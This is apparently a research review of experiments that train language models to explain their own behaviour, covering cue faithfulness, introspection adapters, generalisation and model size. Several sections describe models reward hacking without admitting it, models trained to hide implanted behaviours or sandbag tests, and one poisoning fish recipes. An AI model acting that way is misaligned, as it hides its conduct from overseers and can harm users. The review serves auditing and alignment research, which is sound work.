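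They then switched to reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward. On questions with a cue, the model earned reward by giving the wrong answer that the cue pointed to. They used seven kinds of cue here, five of them absent from the first stage, and the model learned to follow nearly all of them. For those five, the results were:

| Training before the flawed reward | Admitted the cue's influence, before → after reinforcement learning | Unadmitted hacks afterwards, as a share of responses |
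|---|---|---|
| None | 8% → 11% | 88% |
| Learning to admit cues | 43% → 94% | 6% |
| Learning to ignore cues | 4% → 1% | 99% |

In Turpin and colleagues' experiment, admissions became more common during the later training, whereas Binder and colleagues' models lost their skill at predicting their own behaviour if they trained for too long. This is probably because of what the later training reinforced. In Turpin and colleagues' experiment, the admission is part of the reasoning that leads to the rewarded answer, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the admission. Binder and colleagues' second round of training contained only answers, so the models did not practise making predictions.

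A developer who compared these methods before the reinforcement learning would have chosen the wrong one. At that point, the model trained to ignore cues followed a cue without admitting it only 2.5% of the time, compared with 6% for the model trained to admit them. But once reinforcement learning rewarded following cues, the first model stopped resisting them, while the second still admitted when it had used one.

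The 94% covers only answers that a cue influenced, which by then were nearly all of the answers. A model that blamed the cue every time would score even higher, so false admissions have to be counted separately. Hase and Potts compared this method with their own counterfactual simulation training on gpt-oss-120b, and theirs caught more of the real influences with fewer false alarms. Turpin and colleagues' training also reduced accuracy somewhat. On questions without cues, the model's accuracy fell from 73% to 70% after it learned to admit cues, and to about 63% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy also fell, to 65%, in the model that went through reinforcement learning without first learning to admit cues.

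None of these experiments compares concurrent and earlier explanation training on the same model, task and data. Guo and colleagues' stronger results could come from the order of training, the penalty or their easier task, which has only eight possible explanations.

### What models report without explanation training

Models may be able to do some of this tracking without explanation training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky decisions or writing insecure code, without describing the behaviour in words. When asked afterwards, the models could sometimes describe it, an ability the team called *behavioural self-awareness*. The ability is unreliable, and Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, cite later work showing that it is severely limited when the behaviour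 appears only after a narrow trigger.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) follows such self-reports through two changes of behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, or on insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then tried to reverse this by fine-tuning on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the model's responses were and asked the model to rate itself, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

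The self-ratings rose and fell with the behaviour. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between measured and self-rated harmfulness was 0.79, where 1 would mean both scores put the models in the same order. After the repair, however, the ratings improved more than the behaviour did. For the trivia models, self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14, while measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The largest model recovered most of the way, but the two smaller ones remained considerably more harmful than their ratings indicated.

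The two scales don't measure quite the same thing, because Vaugrante and colleagues measured harm by the worst of ten responses to each prompt. Even so, one fell by about three quarters and the other by about two fifths, which is a serious mismatch. A developer who relied on the self-ratings to judge whether a repair had worked would have released some harmful models.

### One adapter for many altered models

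Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train the ability to report behaviour into an adapter that is separate from the model being audited. They start with one base model, usually Llama-3.3-70B, and fine-tune hundreds of copies to have known behaviours. One copy introduces errors when asked to fix spelling, and another brings up tidal pools in any context. They then train a single LoRA adapter that, when added to any of these copies, makes it describe its own behaviour in answer to a general question.

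The adapter's weights are the same for every copy, so the information about which behaviour to report has to come from the copy itself. In a second stage, the researchers train the adapter on pairs of reports so that it prefers accurate reports to invented ones. An auditor can then add it to a new fine-tuned version of the same base model without collecting any labels for that version.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, coupling appeared only with adapters of rank 96 and above. Yet on Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues found that a rank-1 adapter on a single layer achieved 69% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter on every layer. The tasks are quite different. Guo and colleagues' adapter had to learn to predict the answer to each question while its own weights also altered those answers. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter only has to draw out a general description of behaviour stored in other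 weights, which stay fixed. They conclude that it mostly elicits knowledge the model already has.

The adapter seems better at finding newly trained behaviours than ones the base model already had. When the researchers added a hidden behaviour after training the adapter, the model reported it 22–26% of the time. When the behaviour was in the base model throughout the adapter's training, the rate was 8–10%. The adapter would therefore help a developer more with finding the side effects of a new round of training than with finding problems already in the base model.

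False reports are a bigger problem. When a model has none of the behaviours the adapter was trained on, the adapter tends to make it claim to have one anyway. Shenoy and colleagues saw this especially with the base model.

Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the method on Qwen3-14B with seven implanted behaviours, one of which was adding a poisonous ingredient only to fish recipes. The rate of correct reports ranged from 100% for some behaviours to zero for others. Where the rate was near zero, more than 95% of the models' reports described behaviours they didn't have. An auditor who sees only a confident report can't tell whether it is correct. The model was much smaller than the one in Shenoy and colleagues' main experiments, which probably hurt the results.

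Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a new adapter for each model instead. They compare the model's internal activations on its fine-tuning data with those on neutral prompts, and train the adapter to keep that difference active while the model describes itself. The method detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports. It requires the fine-tuning data, which a developer has but an outside auditor often doesn't. The training prompts also begin the model's reply with phrases such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual", which presuppose something to report.

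With either kind of adapter, it is best to treat a report as a lead and test it. If the report is that the model poisons fish recipes, the auditor can ask the model for some fish recipes and check whether it does.

### Models trained to conceal

Guo and colleagues did not train any model to mislead, and they leave open whether accurate explanations would survive if a model learned to deceive. Binder and colleagues didn't test this either. Turpin and colleagues rewarded their model for exploiting cues but not for hiding it, so their result doesn't show what would happen if admitting that it used the cues lowered the model's reward.

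*Spilling the Beans* (2025) comes closer. The researchers fine-tuned models on 770 examples of admitting factual errors, then gave them hidden objectives through a system prompt. When questioned, the models revealed the objectives almost every time, even when the prompt told them not to. But a model can disregard a prompted instruction to conceal more easily than a habit trained into its weights.

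Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to them. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With the adapter, at least one of the ten guesses was right 59% of the time, a modest improvement on the 53% achieved with the next-best tool.

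Another model had learned to exploit the biases of a *reward model*, the program that scores responses during training, and to hide this. It admitted to 16 of its 52 implanted behaviours with the adapter and 2 without. It never revealed that their aim was to get high scores.

The adapter was less informative about two models that a British government team had trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. With the adapter, these models reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for models that didn't sandbag. They didn't identify which tests they were failing on purpose. Shenoy and colleagues still regard this as progress because ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably.

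In all these cases, the training to conceal came before the adapter and did not account for it. Training a model to give false reports with the adapter attached would be a harder test.

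## Do the gains carry over to new inputs and new kinds of question?

Even if a model's behaviour stays the same after explanation training, people will give it inputs, cues and kinds of question that the training didn't include. The gains mostly remain when only the questions are new. They are less reliable when the cue or the form of explanation changes, and weakest when someone asks "why did you do that?".

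### New questions and new cues

The smallest change from training is to new questions that also contain planted cues. Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of the OpenAI model in their main experiments, on MMLU questions with cues, then tested its reasoning on three other datasets. The score is again the geometric mean of the simulator's two success rates.

| Dataset | Before training | After training |
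|---|---|---|
| MMLU (used in training) | 51% | 79% |
| ARC, school science questions | 55% | 90% |
| ETHICS, personal moral dilemmas | 36% | 64% |
| MedQA, medical board exams | 25% | 72% |

The gains on the new datasets were about as large as on MMLU, or larger. The final score was higher on ARC, but that may be because a cue's influence is easier to spot on some questions, not because the model explains itself better on unfamiliar material. If a capable model gets an easy science question wrong and picks the option the cue pointed to, a simulator can guess that the cue was the reason.

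Cheah and colleagues also found good transfer to new tasks. They trained on questions about pairs of sentences and about social situations, then tested on two other datasets. Phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an insertion was influential and whether the model mentioned it, reached 0.691 on these datasets, compared with a best score of 0.664 on the training tasks. Since half the insertions were influential, a correlation of 0.691 means that the model correctly mentioned or omitted them at most about 85% of the time.

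The paper gives the same three top scores (0.664, 0.607 and 0.691) for the models trained with reinforcement learning and for the supervised models, which only answer yes or no. Two kinds of training are very unlikely to produce three scores that all match to three decimal places, so one set is probably a copying error. The abstract attributes the highest two scores to reinforcement learning, so those two probably belong to the models trained that way.

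New cues are slightly further from the training data. In their main experiments, Hase and Potts trained on six kinds of cue and kept another six for testing. Counterfactual simulation training raised gpt-oss-120b's score on MMLU by about 35 points with the training cues. The improvement carried over well to the new cues, and the model reached 81% on them when training included rewritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning alone levelled off at about 67%, so the rewriting improved transfer as well as saving time.

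All of these cues push the model towards an answer. Hase and Potts also tried four that push it away from one, such as a fake code comment that marks an option "INCORRECT answer, do not show to LLM". The dissuading cues changed the answers of Qwen3-235B, a larger open-weight model, 18% of the time, nearly as often as the persuading cues (22%). Training raised the score for persuading cues from 34% to 72%, but the score for dissuading cues rose only from 53% to 57%.

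The model trained on the same four dissuading cues used in the test, according to an appendix. It fitted the training examples perfectly but didn't generalise even to new questions with these familiar cues, scoring only about 57%. The abstract's description of this as a failure to generalise to dissuading cues could wrongly suggest that the model trained only on persuading ones. Hase and Potts cite earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly, but they don't know why the training failed here.

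Cheah and colleagues tested a larger change of cue. They trained models to disclose the influence of a random adverb, then tested them with inserted opinions, and also tried the reverse. Qwen3-8B showed no transfer. Only Llama-3.1-8B did, and only from adverbs to opinions, where it scored 0.178. With about 2,000 test examples, this score is unlikely to be sampling error, but it means the model chose correctly at most about 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

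Cheah and colleagues see the Llama result as suggestive evidence that the model learned a general rule about disclosing what matters. They suggest that adverbs might teach this rule better because they are arbitrary, so the model can't rely on recognising a fixed phrase. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Qwen didn't learn the rule from the same kind of training.

Most real questions don't contain a planted cue. Hase and Potts's test with varied changes to the questions is closer to this case, with changes such as asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture, or about the least instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points on this test, even though the model had trained on changes of this kind. The advantage of seeing the model's reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on a set of questions about justice. On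 MMLU, the simulator became slightly less accurate.

The contrast between 35 points and 2 is partly due to different measures. Suppose a cue changes 20% of a model's answers. A simulator that never detects the cue's influence is still 80% accurate, but its geometric mean is zero, so learning to detect it raises the geometric mean much more than the accuracy. Hase and Potts also selected general questions where the model's answer would surprise the simulator, which makes the test harder. Even so, gains of a point or two are small, and training on cues did not transfer to general questions, or vice versa. Hase and Potts conclude that training may need a wide variety of data.

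### New forms of explanation

A user might also want a different form of explanation from the one the model was trained to give. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) tested this case with Tulu-2, an open-weight model built on Meta's Llama 2. The model classified short texts, such as whether a social media post was positive or negative, and then explained its answer in one of three ways. It could name the most important word, copy the text with that word blanked out, or change the text so that the answer would flip.

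The researchers had no perfect explanations to train on, so they built approximate ones by deleting words. For each word w in a text x that the model had classified as y, they calculated:

influence of w = p(y | x) − p(y | x with w blanked out)

Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for "I hate waking up early", and 0.40 when "hate" is missing. The influence of "hate" is the difference, 0.55. The word with the highest influence became the label for the first two kinds of explanation. For the third, the model replaced that word with one that suited its next most likely answer, as in "I love waking up early".

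An explanation counted as faithful if the edit it implied flipped the model's answer. On the social media posts, the 13-billion-parameter version improved from 14.0% to 25.5% at naming the deciding word, from 11.0% to 20.4% at blanking it out and from 30.3% to 59.5% at changing the text. The scores are low partly because often no single word decides the answer. Even the labels for the first two tasks flipped the answer only 30.4% of the time.

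Training in one form also helped with the others. A model trained only to name the influential word became better at blanking it out and at changing the text, although some of these comparisons used fewer than 50 explanations. This is a real transfer of skill, but perhaps an easy one, because the researchers built all three kinds of label from the same word. A model that has learned to find that word only has to do something different with it.

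The gains carried over less well to new classification tasks, and the results depended on the form of explanation. Training models to name words in social media posts raised the score by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news headlines, but the gains from the other two forms mostly did not carry over. Naming words was also the only form in which the gains held consistently when explanations could include several words.

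Some of the improvement might come from changes in the model's behaviour. After training to name words, the 13-billion-weight model's accuracy at classifying news fell from 81.5% to 59.7%, although Doi and colleagues report no significant drop. A less certain model may change its answers more easily whichever word is blanked out, which would raise the score even if its explanations were no better. Blanking out random words would show how large this effect is.

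In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues tested whether training models to report one kind of preference improves their reports about another. They trained models to choose between options, such as hypothetical flats, according to preferences the researchers had chosen, and then to report how much weight they gave each feature. Hase and Potts point out that this method requires knowing the correct preferences in advance. The training also improved the models' reports about native preferences, which nobody had deliberately trained into them. This matters because an auditor will usually want to know about native preferences, for which exact labels don't exist.

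### From real conversations to planted hints

Training on many kinds of behaviour seems to transfer further than training on one kind of cue. Karvonen and colleagues' CHIVE training draws on thousands of behaviours from real conversations and doesn't target planted hints, so hints are a good test of transfer.

The researchers used two sets of hints. In one, a user describes a conflict from r/AmItheAsshole and adds an opinion, such as "I'm pretty sure the poster is not the asshole". The other contains MMLU questions with five of Hase and Potts's cues. In every test case the model's answer agreed with the hint, and it had to predict whether removing the hint would make a difference. The correct answer was "Yes" in half the cases. The error rates that Karvonen and colleagues report imply the following accuracies, with Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts for comparison:

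| Hints | Model explaining itself | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit opinions | Qwen3-8B | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Reddit opinions | Qwen3.5-397B | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| MMLU cues | Qwen3-8B | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| MMLU cues | Qwen3.5-397B | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Both models improved on both sets. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered "Yes" to almost everything, while Qwen3.5-397B nearly always answered "No". After training, Qwen3.5-397B still answered "Yes" too rarely, so its accuracy understates how well it could tell the two kinds of case apart.

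Opus probably did well on MMLU partly because it knows the subjects. The researchers pointed each cue at a random option, which was sometimes the correct one. When it was, a model that could answer the question correctly would have chosen that option without the cue, so a reader who knows the correct answer can often guess that removing the cue would change nothing.

The researchers also tested the models on new behaviours that CHIVE had found. Some came from held-out WildChat conversations and others from PETRI, an automated auditing tool in which one language model leads another through long scenarios designed to reveal misbehaviour. These scenarios differ considerably from WildChat's everyday requests because they are staged and include system prompts and simulated tools.

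The main measure here is AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Both trained models improved substantially on both sources and came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's score on every set.

Karvonen and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously shown this kind of training to generalise to a setting entirely absent from it. The behaviour and the cues were new, but the questions followed the same template as in training, even in the hint tests. The WildChat and PETRI claims also came from the same pipeline as the training data, so a model could partly succeed by learning which of the pipeline's edits tend to matter.

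There is some evidence for this. When the researchers put back the claims they had filtered out of the main test, the trained models moved ahead of Opus by 0.015 and 0.033 on WildChat. The advantage was mainly on claims with vague causes, where Qwen3-8B scored 0.848 and Opus scored 0.822. When the transcript shows no clear reason, having seen thousands of similar experiments probably helps more than being a better reader.

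### Asking for the cause instead

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no prediction has little practical use by itself, because anyone who can name the edit and run the model can try the edit. To get models to suggest causes that nobody had thought of, they trained the same two models to answer "why did you do that?" with the full report of a CHIVE investigation. The report includes the likely causes, the experiments that supported them and the explanations that experiments had ruled out.

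Five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, predicted whether particular edits would change the model's behaviour in held-out investigations. Each predicted once from the transcript alone and once with the model's explanation as well. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help any of the simulators, but those from the trained models helped the weaker simulators, though they made the strongest ones less accurate.

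The trained explanations were confident and specific, but often wrong. Even unreliable explanations help a weak simulator, because it can infer little from the transcript. A strong simulator already predicts well, and a false but detailed explanation can lead it to drop a correct prediction. People who know the model well might be misled in the same way.

The form of the training reports may encourage this. The report on the `randomNum` function includes a rate that the CHIVE agent measured by running the model, which gave the correct range about 97% of the time when the parameters were called `a` and `b`. When the trained model writes a similar report about a new conversation, it hasn't run any experiments, so the results it gives are only predictions. But training on a short paragraph instead of a full report made no consistent difference, so removing the invented experiments would probably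 not be enough.

These results look worse than those of Mayne and colleagues, who found that explanations from untrained models helped predictors. The models in that study judged short lists of facts, so their judgements had few possible causes. CHIVE covers unusual behaviour in long, messy conversations. In one case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

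Karvonen and colleagues think their tests may understate what the models learned, since an explanation can be largely correct without addressing the specific edit being tested. For behaviours with a single clear trigger, all the trained models named the trigger more often than before training. They treat this result as preliminary because the same pipeline produced both the training data and the test. In the tests with planted hints, the free-form explanations clearly improved only for the larger model.

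### When nobody knows which cue to ask about

When a question names an edit, someone has already searched the prompt, picked out a feature and described the behaviour it might affect. The model only has to say whether the feature has that effect. If the model is asked to name the cause instead, it has to search the prompt itself.

On the Reddit posts, Opus did better when it was given a claim to judge than when it was asked an open question about the same transcripts. Given a claim about the effect of removing the user's opinion, it was right 78% of the time for one model and 65% for the other. When the researchers asked why the model had reached its verdict, Opus cited the user's opinion every time, including in the half of cases where the opinion had made little difference, so it did no better than chance. The opinion was an obvious and plausible cause, and the open question didn't prompt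 Opus to check whether the verdict would have been the same without it.

Asking about every possible cause in turn wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a prompt has 50 features that might have mattered, only one did, and the model judges each correctly 80% of the time. It will probably say "Yes" to the real cause, but also to about ten of the other 49, so only about 8% of its "Yes" answers will be correct. In a test like CHIVE's, where half the claims are true, 80% of the model's "Yes" answers would be correct.

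The user's own suspicions may not include the real cause either. When Karvonen and colleagues ran CHIVE on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on, one prompt asked the model to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A user who asked whether the show's fame had mattered would have missed the real cause, and few people would think to ask about the order of the list.

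Strong models can help by suggesting possible causes. Karvonen and colleagues took four puzzling behaviours that other researchers had explained with an interpretability tool that tries to read a model's internal activations. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. The team described each behaviour to two older versions of Opus and asked for five guesses at the cause. Both versions had the published explanation among their first three guesses in at least six out of ten attempts. The test was small, and none of the four causes was very surprising in hindsight, but the team expects that a frontier model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to get roughly the right cause.

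If they are right, the harder task is to tell which guess is correct, and a model trained to predict the effects of edits could help with that. A user could collect guesses from a strong model, have the trained model rank them, and then run the edits for only the most promising few. This takes much less work than running every edit, and a false "Yes" leads to only one unnecessary experiment. The method doesn't work for causes that no edit can isolate, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. The user would then have to rely on the model's explanation without being able to check it.

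## Does it work in small models?

Models with 4 to 8 billion weights can learn to answer yes-or-no questions about their own behaviour, or to describe it by filling in a template. It is less clear whether they can explain themselves usefully in their own words, partly because few experiments compare models that differ only in size.

### Before training

Qwen3-8B explains itself badly without explanation training. It scored 14–18% on Guo and colleagues' three tasks with a few worked examples in the prompt, and they conclude that it has no native ability to explain itself. Li and colleagues had similarly found that models don't always have this ability and may have to acquire it through fine-tuning.

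The scores are so low that they probably don't measure only how much information the model has about its own behaviour. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time on the hint task and 25% of the time on the other two, and Qwen3-8B scored below 25% on both of those. A model can only score well below chance by repeatedly making the same mistakes or by not following the template. In either case, it could have some information that the score doesn't measure.

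Results from other ways of asking the question support Guo and colleagues' conclusion better. In Li and colleagues' test, the untrained Qwen3-8B rarely reported that removing the hint would change its answer (8.6% of the time). When Karvonen and colleagues asked it a similar yes-or-no question, it answered "Yes" at least 99% of the time, whether or not the hint had made a difference. Its reply seems to depend on the wording of the question and hardly at all on the hint's effect.

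A better prompt might still help. Hase and Potts tried four prompts on Qwen3-235B to make its reasoning more faithful. The best one described the test to the model and raised its score by 11 points, compared with about 36 points from training. On gpt-oss-120b, they raised the reasoning effort instead, which made little difference. Both models are large, and for Qwen3-8B, Guo and colleagues report results only for the prompt with worked examples. Their template also makes the model reply before it can work through the question without the hint. Letting it do so might help a small model a lot.

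Studies of models that were not trained to explain themselves disagree about how much size matters. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with every increase in size across six Qwen 3 models, but they saw no clear trend among proprietary models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a much stronger effect. The models it tested explained a prediction by editing the input so that their prediction would change. These edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size, after controlling for the dataset, model family and prompting strategy.

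That trend can't continue for long, since eight doublings would add 96 points. Some of the trend may reflect general ability. A stronger model is better at rewriting a negative review as a clearly positive one and at recognising the result as positive, so its edits could work more often even with no improvement in self-knowledge.

### The coupling in four more models

Guo and colleagues repeated their regularised hint training on four other models. Self was higher than Orig in all four, both for exact matches and when they scored the template's two slots separately.

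| Model | Weights | Design | What training updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | Dense | All weights |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | Dense | All weights |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | Mixture of experts | All weights |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | Dense | A rank-128 LoRA adapter |

Coupling can therefore occur in a model half the size of Qwen3-8B and in models from other developers. But these runs don't show whether it gets stronger or weaker with size, because the models differ in other ways too. For example, gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, so it does less computation per token than a dense model of the same size. The researchers used LoRA for Qwen3-32B because updating all its weights would have cost too much. On Qwen3-8B, LoRA had produced coupling only at rank 96 or higher, and it caused less drift than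 full training. If the gap between Self and Orig were smaller in the 32B model, the adapter could be the reason.

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B are the cleanest pair to compare, since they share a family, a design and a training method. Even for this pair, it would be better to compare Self than the gap, because the gap also grows with drift.

All four runs used the hint questions and the behavioural penalty. Guo and colleagues used only Qwen3-8B to test the Reddit verdicts, the refusals, training without the penalty and deliberately false labels. A 4B model might need a stronger penalty or tolerate fewer false labels. No independent team seems to have published a replication of introspective coupling. Replicating it would take fairly little work and compute, since the code is public and the original training runs were short.

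Small models have one practical advantage for this research because hints change their answers more often. Removing the hint changed Qwen3-8B's answer on about two thirds of Li and colleagues' test questions, whereas Hase and Potts's cues changed about 35% of gpt-oss-120b's answers and 22% of Qwen3-235B's. This is only a rough comparison, since the cues and question formats differed. But Karvonen and colleagues also had trouble getting enough usable cases from a large model. Qwen3.5-397B so rarely gave a consistently wrong answer on MMLU that they couldn't restrict their test to wrong answers. As models improve, researchers will find it harder to collect enough cases where a simple hint changes the answer.

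### When an 8B model blames every hint

Size seems to matter more when the model has to name the cause itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on CHIVE's written reports, then asked them why they had given particular answers to prompts with planted hints. A judge model checked whether each explanation attributed the answer to the hint. An explanation counted as correct if it credited the hint when the hint had changed the answer, or didn't credit it when the hint had made little difference.

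Accuracy rose from 59% to 68% for the 397B model and did not improve for the 8B model. The rates behind these figures show that training did change the 8B model's explanations a great deal:

| Model | Hints | Blamed the hint when it mattered, before → after training | Blamed the hint when it made little difference, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reddit opinions | 1% → 84% | 1% → 82% |
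| Qwen3-8B | MMLU cues | 9% → 59% | 1% → 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Reddit opinions | 0% → 61% | 0% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | MMLU cues | 38% → 70% | 3% → 29% |

Before training, the 8B model's explanations almost never cited a hint as an influence on its answer. After training, they cited the hint most of the time, and almost as often when it had made little difference. The model had learned to give hints as a reason, but not to distinguish hints that affected its answer from those that barely did. A test limited to cases where the hint had changed the answer would have shown a large improvement and missed this problem.

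The 397B model did learn to tell some of these cases apart, mainly on the Reddit posts, where its accuracy rose from 50% to 65%. On MMLU, its accuracy rose only from about 67% to 70%, because false attributions increased nearly as much as correct ones.

The yes-or-no questions, on which Qwen3-8B did much better, came from the same investigations. A separate copy of the model trained on those questions reached 87% on the Reddit hints. So an 8B model could learn from these investigations to tell when hints matter, at least if it only had to judge a cause someone else had named.

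The comparison between the two models doesn't isolate the effect of size either. Claude Opus investigated Qwen3-8B, while Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself. The 397B model also trained on more reports (33,922, compared with 21,780 for the 8B model). Although Opus is a stronger investigator, its reports could have hurt the 8B model. If Opus found causes that an 8B model can't identify, training on its reports might mostly have taught the model to name causes confidently. Training the 8B model on its own investigations, or on the same number of reports as the 397B model, would help separate these effects from the effect of size.

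Greater size also didn't make the explanations reliable, since those of both models misled strong simulators on ordinary conversations.

### Size in counterfactual simulation training

Hase and Potts also trained three sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on MMLU questions with types of cue that were not in the training data. The score is again the geometric mean of the simulator's two success rates.

The 4B and 235B models both scored 35% before training. After training, the 4B model scored 61% and the 235B model scored 70%. Hase and Potts conclude that larger models aren't necessarily more faithful before training but generalise better from it.

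With scores of 70% and 61%, both models would still leave out many of the influences on their answers. If the simulator never raised a false alarm, a score of 70% would mean that it detected 49% of the cases where a cue had changed the answer, and a score of 61% would mean that it detected 37%. If it raised false alarms in 10% of the other cases, the figures would be 54% and 41%.

The 235B model did not clearly outperform the mid-sized Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token, fewer than the 4B model does. The 30B model reported real influences more often than the 235B model did, but it also reported more influences that weren't there. In a separate comparison, gpt-oss-120b was easier to monitor after training than Qwen3-235B, which is about twice its size. The model family, or the developer's earlier training, may matter as much as the number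 of weights.

The researchers also trained the two smaller Qwen models at five times the learning rate of the largest, and they set the number of passes through the data separately for the 4B model. They chose these settings so that each model would fit its training data well, which makes it less likely that the 4B model was undertrained. Its lower score on new cues probably reflects weaker generalisation, at least with these settings.

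Hase and Potts did a small run of this kind of training on gpt-oss-20b, using 800 training questions. It took about two and a half hours and cost about $6.25. The score on test questions rose from 47% to 82%, though they used only one random seed.

### Fixed answers and free explanations

The 4B result suggests that a small model can handle free-form writing. The 4B model wrote its own reasoning and learned to disclose cues that it had often left out before. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B likewise learned to mention inserted opinions in the Phi-CCT experiments, although only Llama showed any transfer between kinds of insertion. These models were trained on planted cues, whereas the 8B model in the CHIVE experiment was trained on reports about ordinary conversations and had to apply what it had learned to a very different kind of prompt.

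A model with 8 billion weights seems to be large enough when it chooses from fixed answers, even if the behaviour is varied. On CHIVE's yes-or-no claims from WildChat, Qwen3-8B's AUROC was 0.001 below that of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts, and Qwen3.5-397B's was 0.013 above it. Each Qwen model answered claims about its own behaviour, so the two sets of claims differ, but random error could explain both differences from Opus. A developer who only wants to rank possible causes before testing them might therefore get little benefit from a much larger model.

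There is no known model size at which this training works reliably for free-form explanations of ordinary conversations. A larger model may not help if the training data lacks the necessary information. In the Self-CTRL experiments, for example, Qwen3-8B's rules hardly became more informative because the model complied with almost every training request. A larger model that complied just as often would have had the same problem.

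### Below 4 billion weights

Qwen3-4B is the smallest model in which anyone seems to have tested introspective coupling. Models smaller than that can sometimes give useful explanations without special training. In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-0.6B's explanations helped the predictors, though less than those of any other model.

The closest training experiment at this scale, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026), tested a different ability, which was whether models could detect disturbances to their own activations. In one task, the model had to identify the sentence where the researchers had made the disturbance. Models with as few as 2 billion weights performed well above chance without training, but Llama-3.2-1B did no better than chance.

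The researchers then fine-tuned each model on examples made by disturbing its own activations. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy at finding the sentence rose from 9.6% to 60.6%. Its accuracy at comparing the strengths of disturbances, a task it had not trained on, rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Its scores on standard tests of general ability hardly changed.

So a model with only a billion weights can learn to report something about its own processing in a fixed format. But explaining an answer is a different task from finding a disturbance that researchers have added. It requires the model to identify which part of a prompt influenced it, or to predict what it would do without that part. Running Guo and colleagues' hint training on the same 1B model would show whether it can learn this too.

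## Does the model use knowledge of itself that an outside model lacks?

A model can describe its own behaviour correctly without any special knowledge of itself. After training on thousands of examples of how it reacts to hints, Qwen3-8B may learn that it tends to follow them on hard questions. Another model could learn the same thing from the same examples. To test for *privileged access*, meaning information that only the model itself can use, researchers train an outside model on the same evidence and check whether it predicts the first model's behaviour as well as the first model does.

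### The outsider test

Binder and colleagues set out the standard version of the test in their work on self-prediction:

1. Train a model, M1, to predict its own behaviour.
2. Record how M1 behaves after this training, and train a different model, M2, to predict that behaviour from the same number and mix of examples.
3. Ask both models to predict what M1 would do on datasets absent from the training.
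4. Repeat the test with the two models' roles swapped.

Training M1 changes its behaviour slightly, so M2's examples describe the tested model a little more accurately than M1's do. If both models relied only on their examples, M1 should have no consistent advantage. Swapping the roles helps rule out the simpler explanation that M2 did worse because it is a weaker model.

Most of the questions were about short answers, such as the second character of the animal the model would name next, or whether it would choose the more short-sighted of two options. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles swapped, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. GPT-3.5's advantage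 in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

More examples didn't help the outside model much. In a separate set of runs, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

The trained models also had some information about how likely their answers were that wasn't in the training labels. Suppose a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%. The label for the second character is "a", the most likely one, but a well-calibrated model would give "a" a probability of 70% and "e" 30%. On this kind of question, self-prediction training reduced Llama's average calibration error from 23.0 points to 8.7, while training it to predict the other model left an error of 21.3. But when Llama had to predict the ethical stance of its answer, training it to predict itself gave worse calibration than training it to predict the other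 model.

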